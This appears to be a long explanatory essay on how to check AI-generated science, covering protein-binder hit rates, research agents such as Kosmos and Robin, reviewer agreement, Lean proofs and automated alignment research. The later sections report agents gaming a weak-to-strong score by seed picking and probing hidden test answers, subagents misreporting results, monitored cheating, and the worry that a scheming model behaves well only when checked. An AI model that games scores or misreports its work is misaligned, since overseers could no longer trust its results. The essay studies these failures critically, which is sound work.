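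The share that binds, or hit rate, tests the whole process but doesn't directly measure the filter. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 designs would bind, and the filter keeps half of these and 2 percent of the rest. It passes 50 binders and 198 failures, for a hit rate of 20 percent. On a harder target where only 0.1 percent of designs would bind, the same filter passes 5 binders and about 200 failures, and the hit rate drops to about 2 percent.

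To measure how well the filter works, a laboratory would also have to test designs that the filter rejected. In the first example, only about one in 200 of those would bind, so testing a few dozen would probably find no binders. A cheaper option is to test designs with a wide range of scores and see whether the hit rate rises with confidence.

### Claude's binders

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio, which runs protein design competitions, made and tested the designs. According to Adaptyv's totals, quoted in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026), 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 26.8 percent. Anthropic gives 10 to 15 percent as typical. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (Constantin, 2026)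 reports that results varied greatly between targets, from 80 percent for the protein TREM2 to none of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, the one target where Claude failed.

The share of designs that bound is more informative than the number of targets with at least one binder, which was 14 out of 15. Claude submitted an average of 88 designs per target. If each design had a 3 percent chance of binding, a target would have a 93 percent chance of getting at least one binder, which is about 14 out of 15.

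Claude also did better than the human entrants in Adaptyv's earlier competitions. The entrants' hit rate was 38.3 percent on TREM2, and on another target, RBX1, it was 3.7 percent against Claude's 40 percent. Claus Wilke, who writes about computational biology, asked how Claude managed this with the same kinds of design tools as everyone else. Claude had also worked from a 16,000-word prompt that Wilke thought must have come from an expert. His possible explanations included newer tools, published results on the same well-known targets, and luck.

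Two days later, Wilke's *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026) attributed the result to the filter. Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer, had pointed out that the prompt told Claude to score designs with ESMFold2, a structure predictor only a few months old that he considers faster and more accurate than its competitors. He also estimated that designers could get binders of similar quality for under $200 by running the tools themselves, compared with about $20,000 using Claude.

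This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by using ESMFold2 and an older predictor to choose designs from the same pool, then making both sets. If it is right, much of the credit for the improvement over earlier competitions belongs to the filter and to whoever wrote the prompt. Claude would still deserve credit for carrying out a long technical process that usually needs a specialist.

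### GPT-6.2's binders

OpenAI's November 2026 project suggests that a good filter isn't enough. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 designed proteins using reasoning and ordinary code, whereas Claude had run specialised design programs. In the binder experiment, GPT-6.2 produced the shapes and a specialised model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the sequences. Two structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava then made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) showed evidence of binding.

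So a project that used ESMFold2 as part of its filter got less than half of Claude's hit rate. The two projects had different targets and used the filter differently, but the protein shapes they put through it probably matter too. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the result with the 19 percent reported in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes. That comparison has the same weakness, because the two studies did not test the same targets side by side.

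| Target | GPT-6.2 designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

IL-17A accounts for half of the hits. If the 322 designs were divided evenly among the five targets, the hit rate was about 28 percent for IL-17A and under 2 percent for TrkA. OpenAI stresses that every target had at least one binder, but for TrkA that depends on a single result. If the assay wrongly reported binding for 1 percent of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 hits would be false.

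It is also unclear how much GPT-6.2's shapes contributed. A good control would be to put shapes from a simple program, or random variations on known small proteins, through the same sequence model and filters. If 5 percent of those bound, GPT-6.2's shapes would have doubled the rate, and about half of the 35 binders could have been expected without them.

OpenAI's other laboratory tests had success rates much higher than 10.9 percent, but the rates aren't comparable because these tests involved the easier task of redesigning proteins that already worked. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 percent) bound their target. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66 percent) kept their binding.

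### What a binding test leaves open

A design counts as one hit whether it binds weakly or strongly. The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration of free binder at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. At a free binder concentration *c*, the share with a binder attached is *c* / (*c* + *K*). Adaptyv Bio reports that the best previous binder for the enzyme 15-PGDH had a *K* of 1,700 nanomolar, while Claude's best had a *K* of 33.4 nanomolar. At a concentration of 100 nanomolar, the older binder would occupy about 6 percent of the enzyme molecules and the new one about 75 percent. Faisal says that OpenAI published no dissociation constants for its designs.

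Even a strong binder may do nothing useful. Some tumours switch off immune cells by attaching PD-L1 to a protein on those cells called PD-1. A binder that covers the part of PD-L1 that touches PD-1 could block the signal, while one on the far side might leave it unchanged, however tightly it bound. A binder could also stick to other proteins, break down quickly in the blood or provoke an immune reaction. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety for later testing. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and plans to test whether the proteins do anything useful once attached.

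Binding also does not confirm the predicted structure that got the design through the filter, because a design can bind its target with a different shape or at a different place. Checking the prediction requires an experimental structure of the two proteins bound together.

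## Research agents that write up their own findings

Researchers can test a protein design in the laboratory by mixing it with its target. Some language-model agents instead write reports that draw conclusions from data and published papers. These reports are harder to test because a conclusion can be wrong even if every number in the report is right.

### Kosmos and its citations

Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal from a scientist and works on them for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it works in cycles of up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. Summaries of the results go into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes up three or four findings, each with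 about 25 claims. Every statement links to a paper or to a notebook, a file containing the code for an analysis and its output.

These links restore some of the traceability that Ding and colleagues found missing from language-model agents. They show where a statement came from, but not whether it is correct. In one notebook, the agent reported a very strong correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and a type of membrane fat in mice. An expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. The agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

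That expert was one of several who graded 102 statements from three reports. The graders could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to find their own evidence. The published percentages imply the counts below.

| Type of statement | The expert's task | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeat the analysis on the same data | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Look for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
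| Interpretation | Judge whether it follows from the results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

If about 79 percent of claims are right, a finding with 25 claims will contain about five mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, only about one finding in 300 will have none. Many mistakes will be harmless, because the main conclusion can still hold when a secondary correlation is wrong. Mistakes in interpretation are more serious because the interpretation is often the main conclusion.

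### Why interpretation scored lowest

Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong.

One rejected statement came from a study of mice whose brains had cooled after researchers activated certain neurons. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane lipid in these mice, compared with 30.0 percent in mice that had the same neurons activated but stayed warm. Kosmos inferred that the cooled brains were remodelling their membranes to cope with the cold. But the figure in untreated mice was 30.6 percent, which did not differ reliably from either. The cooled mice were slightly closer to normal than the warm ones, which is hard to reconcile with a special adaptation to cold. The expert cited the untreated mice as an objection and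 also doubted that such a small change would affect how the membranes work.

A single notebook or paper cannot show whether a statement like this is true. Kosmos had the numbers right, but it also needed to account for the size of the difference, what the untreated group's results implied, and other possible explanations for the result.

The 57.9 percent may also overstate accuracy, because the experts were told to assume that the underlying results were correct and to judge only the inference. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50 percent. The 57.9 percent is also imprecise because it comes from only 19 statements, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to 80 percent.

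The team presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduce results that other scientists had already obtained. In one of the three, Kosmos analysed data from the cooling study before that study was published and reached the same main conclusion, that cooling mainly alters how the brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules matched the original ones almost exactly (R² = 0.998). This is a good positive control for the calculations, but the comparison could not detect errors in the measurements, because both analyses used the same ones.

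The discovery that the team calls new and clinically relevant concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons there have less active genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a certain lipid on the inside of the cell membrane. When this lipid appears on the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to engulf the neuron. Genes for engulfing also became more active in those immune cells as the mice aged, so Kosmos proposed that the immune cells were removing the neurons.

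The team found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable one in human brain tissue. These checks give the gene pattern independent support, but they measured only gene activity. They did not measure the lipid on the surface of the neurons or show immune cells engulfing them, so the proposed mechanism is still an interpretation, the type of statement Kosmos most often got wrong.

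### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

Robin, an earlier system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes experiments for people to carry out and then analyses the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested using a drug to help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, engulf the debris that light-sensing cells shed. It ranked 30 existing drugs, and people tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, worked by blocking an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed more candidates, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

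Researchers exposed cells in a dish to a drug for an hour, then added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Robin had recommended using real debris from light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. The result therefore shows that ripasudil makes these cells swallow more beads, but not that the cells would clear more debris, that a living retina would respond the same way, or that anyone would see better.

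Even the size of the effect depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The instrument measures each cell's brightness, and the analyst decides which cells to count and how to summarise them. If the share of cells above a brightness threshold rises from 2 to 15 percent, for example, that share has increased 7.5-fold, but the average brightness of all the cells may not double. A later account of the work gives the agent's figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human one.

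Robin can run the same analysis ten times and look for a consensus. This reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but does not help with a mistake that the agent makes every time.

Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, rose threefold, and the team called ABCA1 a possible new drug target. But any cell that engulfs more material may need to pump out more fat, so the rise may not be specific to Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. They could test this by increasing engulfing with an unrelated drug and measuring ABCA1 again.

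### Was ripasudil a new idea?

Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. One paper that Robin found had shown that Y-27632 helps poorly performing retinal cells from human donors engulf material, and researchers also knew that this engulfing is impaired in patients. Robin's contribution was to connect these facts and apply them to a drug already approved for use in the eye.

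Some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomes this as a sign that people find the idea believable. His team says it would have been very hard to reach without Robin but grants that it was not a bold leap. Both sides may be right, since a connection can be easy to follow and still go unnoticed for years. The novelty claim seems sound if limited to this use of this class of drug, but, as with MatterGen's oxide, it depends on how thoroughly someone searched for earlier work.

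The claim of utility has become more modest, going from "a novel treatment" in the 2025 abstract to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the abstract of the Nature version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026). In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report that the published work includes validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue and are a closer model of the eye than a laboratory cell line. According to Nature Asia, the team says that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

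### Google's Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and uses a language model to compare them two at a time in a tournament. It doesn't analyse experiments, so people have to test its ideas and interpret the results. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in three areas of biomedicine. In one, a research group had reached an explanation for how certain genes spread between bacteria but had not yet published it, and Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation.

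In another, the team looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Some evidence already supported these three. One, binimetinib, had limited success in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

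The team then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the new list, and one, KIRA6, had a substantial effect. The table gives the concentration at which KIRA6 had half its maximum effect on each cell type, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
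| TK6, non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, by factors of about 5 and 10. A dose high enough to stop those cancer cells would harm the healthy cells more. The team suggests that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests mainly on one cell line.

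Four successes out of eight drugs is hard to judge without knowing how often other drugs would pass the same test. Oncologists also chose all eight, so some of the credit belongs to them. A fairer test of Co-Scientist would compare its candidates with ones that the same oncologists picked without it.

### A small comparison in liver tissue

The liver experiment did compare the AI's choices with a human scientist's. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew miniature livers from human stem cells and added a protein that causes scarring. They asked Co-Scientist which of the enzymes and other proteins that control access to DNA might be involved, and it suggested three targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring without harming the cells, while the drug against the third did not work and was toxic. One of the scientists, Gary Peltz,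 had chosen two other targets from the literature, and drugs against both failed.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did, which is encouraging but very weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than a scientist. If Co-Scientist had received three of the five targets at random, it would have got both of the working ones 30 percent of the time.

One successful drug, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer, which could shorten the route to a trial. But Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so they tested only whether the drugs prevent scars from forming. Patients usually have scars that have built up over years, and a drug that prevents new scars may not reverse existing ones.

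### Recovering a method that people had already found

These biological tests can take years to reach a firm answer. Tests in AI research are faster, because an evaluator can give an agent a problem that people have recently solved and compare its results with theirs.

Suppose an agent is asked to invent a better way to train a model. The old method scores 50 on a test, and a recent human method that the agent has not seen scores 60. If the agent's method scores 52, it has achieved 20 percent of the human gain.

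If the agent's write-up presents this as a breakthrough, the evaluator can see that it is exaggerated by comparing the result with what the human method achieved. Someone with only the write-up could not make that comparison. But the test is only useful for a short time, because newer models may learn the human method in training once it is public. A high score could then reflect a model's ability to use a known idea rather than to invent one.

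### Asking the people who know the question best

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" for the many research questions that have no single number to aim for. The researchers gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded each paper the agent wrote as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

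One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credit for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the original authors scored the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

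Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results. Some subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five errors. The serious errors were in what the agents chose to test and what they concluded. The agent working on tables tried six ideas, rejected them all within 14 hours and then argued that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

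These failures resemble Kosmos's weakness in interpretation. An analysis can be accurate and reproducible but too narrow to support its conclusion. Checking the code would not reveal this, because the code works as intended.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that a machine had written them. The agents also could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have led one to make its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team members doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and again got underpowered experiments and no new contribution. That agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. The similar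 outcome makes it less likely that the first run failed because of its agent software, though the two runs shared a question and an evaluation team.

### Can models review the papers instead?

Both agents also sent drafts to other models for review. One reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it found much of what the human experts later found. Its final review of the paper about tables included Nguyen's main objection, that the failure of six measures did not prove that no measure could work. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews had listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

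The model reviewers were also too lenient. The subagent usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports.

The agreement on rejection is weak evidence that the subagent can judge quality. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point themselves. A proper test would mix good papers with bad ones and measure how often the subagent tells them apart.

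A program's rate of agreement with human reviewers could mislead. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, a program that rejects every paper will match the committee's decisions 75 percent of the time, about as often as the two human committees agreed. An evaluator would need to report separately how many good papers the program accepts and how many bad ones it rejects.

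Four language models acting as judges all preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of rival systems on 15 research goals. Human experts ranked the proposals of four systems on 11 of these goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals a gap that small could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences appear to agree with the ratings from the system's own tournament, but the experts' results are too close to confirm that a higher rating means a better hypothesis.

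Submitting machine-written papers to human reviewers without revealing their origin avoids some of these problems, but developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 will be accepted 88 percent of the time. One of three papers written by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. That result is easier to interpret than an acceptance reported alone because the developers disclosed all three attempts.

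### More ideas than anyone can test

A 12-hour Kosmos run produces 75 to 100 claims for people to check. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two hours for a typical data analysis. If every claim took that long to check, one run would require 150 to 200 hours of checking, or about a month of full-time work. Literature claims may be quicker to check, but testing a proposed mechanism in the laboratory could take far longer.

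Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science and asks how anyone will validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A laboratory that tests as many ideas as before can still build up a backlog if it generates them faster.

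## How much checking is enough when few outputs can be tested

When a system produces more ideas than anyone can test, people use quick checks for most and save the slow checks for a few. How much a quick check proves depends on both its accuracy and what share of the ideas were right to begin with.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 5 percent are true. A quick check that passes 90 percent of the true candidates and 10 percent of the false ones will pass 45 of the 50 true candidates and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 candidates that pass, or 32 percent, are true, even though the check classifies 90 percent of all candidates correctly.

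In general, let *p* be the share of candidates that are true (the base rate), *s* the share of true candidates that pass, and *f* the share of false candidates that pass. The share of passes that are right is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half of the candidates were true, 90 percent of those that passed the check would be true. If only one candidate in 200 were true, only 4 percent of those that passed the same check would be. A system that proposes bolder ideas therefore needs stricter checking. If 5 percent of candidates were true, the check could pass only about one in every 190 false candidates for 90 percent of passes to be right.

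A rate of 32 percent is good enough for choosing experiments, but not for adding the check's 140 passes to a database of established facts. A laboratory that tested the original candidates in random order would need about 20 tests to find each true one. If it tested only the passes, it would need about three.

Projects rarely know all three numbers. They can estimate *s* from positive controls and *f* from negative controls, but to estimate *p* they have to test a random sample thoroughly.

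### When two checks share a weakness

A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the share of passing candidates that are correct from 32 to 81 percent. Suppose instead that half of the 95 false candidates that passed the first check did so because of a weakness the second check shares. For instance, two programs that analyse the same X-ray pattern could both miss disorder between tin and antimony. That half would all pass again, and the second check would catch nine in ten of the rest.

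| Checks | True passes | False passes | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, independent | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two, with a shared weakness | 40.5 | 52.3 | 44% |
| Three, independent | 36.5 | 1.0 | 97% |
| Three, with a shared weakness | 36.5 | 48.0 | 43% |

When the checks share a weakness, the third check makes the result slightly worse, because it catches almost none of the remaining false candidates and still rejects a tenth of the true ones.

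A project can measure this overlap by running both checks on candidates it knows are false. If each check wrongly passes 10 out of 100 and their errors are independent, about one candidate should pass both. If six do, the second check adds much less than its own error rate suggests.

### Auditing a random sample

People can also test a few outputs thoroughly and use the results to estimate how many of the others are wrong. If a fraction *r* of all outputs are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 percent once *r* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So if 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks are as informative for a set of 381,000 crystals as for a set of 30,000.

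The approximation is a little loose for small samples. With ten checks it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent. Subtracting the exact bound from 100 percent gives the lower bound of 74 percent for Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random crystals, all of which had known structure types.

An audit that finds problems needs a different calculation. The A-Lab team reanalysed 40 results and judged four inconclusive. That count has no sampling error because the team checked all 40. But if the 40 are treated as a random sample of what the A-Lab would produce in future, the true rate of inconclusive results could be as high as 21 percent. The reanalysis also used the same X-ray patterns as the original work, so it could reveal only the problems visible in them. If auditors recognise only half of the errors they examine, a clean audit of *n* outputs limits the error rate to about 6/*n*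 rather than 3/*n*.

None of this works for hand-picked results. The team with 1,000 candidates could confirm ten true ones and publish only those. A reader who mistook them for a random sample would conclude that at least 74 percent of the candidates were right, when 95 percent were wrong. Hand-picked successes show that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. Hand-picked failures, such as MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide, have the same limitation. Projects can avoid this problem with little extra effort by having someone other than the developers draw the sample at random before anyone has examined the outputs, and by publishing every result.

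### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can catch nearly every wrong result. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

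Three out of 722 papers is 0.4 percent, but that counts only the errors found within a day. A more useful denominator is the number of problems the model was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI put this number at about 4,000, so reported progress covers roughly 9 percent of them.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. By itself this is weak evidence for Lean, since a single random error had a 55 percent chance of falling among the manuscripts without code. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from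 the earlier ones. Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee, but such bugs are rare. If Lean let through one false proof in 10,000, then 99.8 percent of the passes in the earlier example would be right.

However, Lean checks a proof of the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because nobody could finish a proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because Lean can accept a proof of it. If the code also required *n* to be less than 3, for example, no number would qualify, and the statement would be trivially true.

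Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, though an impressive one. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

Checking a theorem's statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. It describes Axiom's proof as the strongest evidence that those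 definitions are right.

Proving the theorem partly checks its definitions. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still true, and Lean would accept the proof.

Outsiders also need to be able to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory processing it. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People have yet to run these tests for many of the OpenAI papers, though the author has no reason to think the code would fail them.

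### Alignment research with a score

Experimental science has nothing like Lean, but in some AI research a computer can at least score each attempt. This includes parts of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of nine Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model gets 75 percent right after training by that teacher and would get 80 percent right after training on correct answers, the score is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them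 reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. They worked out hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. In the maths questions, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could do well by choosing it and ignoring the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team had not predicted any of these tricks, but caught and disqualified the entries that used them.

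Wen and colleagues set aside questions of a different kind or difficulty, partly to see whether methods worked beyond familiar data. In maths and coding, this safeguard shared a weakness with the main test. Methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on the set-aside questions, presumably because those questions had the same quirks.

Testing the methods on entirely new datasets was more informative. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding.

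The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and found no gain beyond the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its earlier score as 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that produced the headline figure of 0.97.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put more safeguards in place from the start. Their agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public tests. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that did not improve results on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

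| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A hidden test that the agents never saw | Methods tuned to the public tests |
| Simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour | Good behaviour only in the format of the tests |
| A repeat on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Tricks that work on only one model |
| A description of each method, frozen before the results | Explanations invented afterwards |
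| A program that reads the code before training begins | Use of test data or help from stronger models |

For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The simulated conversations also showed improvement in almost every case. They are less biased evidence, because the team used the hidden test to choose which methods to take further but did not use the conversations to make any choices.

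The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison is weaker because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that luck inflates the highest of so many noisy scores, as it would the highest of 688 hydrogen readings.

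A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the program caught. If it caught half, the true rate would be about 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and reviewed the flagged attempts, so the reviewer may well have had the same blind spots as the agents.

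In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This trial is closer to the case that matters most, where a weaker model helps align a stronger one. The early version's score in the simulated conversations rose to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to raise this same score, so the conversations were no longer an independent test.

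### Claims about systems that do not exist yet

Researchers can settle by experiment whether a training method makes a particular model lie less on a particular test, but they can't settle in the same way whether a future model, more capable than any today, will behave well once it has the power to do serious harm. No test set exists for that claim, because nobody has the model or could safely give it that power just to see what it does.

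The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He classifies research by how people can judge it. Some projects can be judged by a number that researchers try to improve. Normal science, such as biology, usually has no single number, but experiments keep correcting its ideas. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little but think and argue, and they often fail to agree.

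Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. He expects it to be about as easy to judge as biology, with the added advantage that experiments on AI models run at computer speed. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, which includes overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work.

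Part of this plan relies on extrapolation. Suppose people can judge a model's answers to easy and medium problems, but not to hard ones. They can train it on the easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on the medium ones. If it does, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on the hard ones too. Carlsmith concedes that this fails if the model is scheming, or deliberately hiding its real goals, because it could behave well whenever people can check.

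In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no model is scheming to sabotage it. They focus on the final step, combining all the evidence into a probability that the next model is safe. In their example, ten papers each suggest that the next model is not scheming, but all rest on the same assumption about how such models work.

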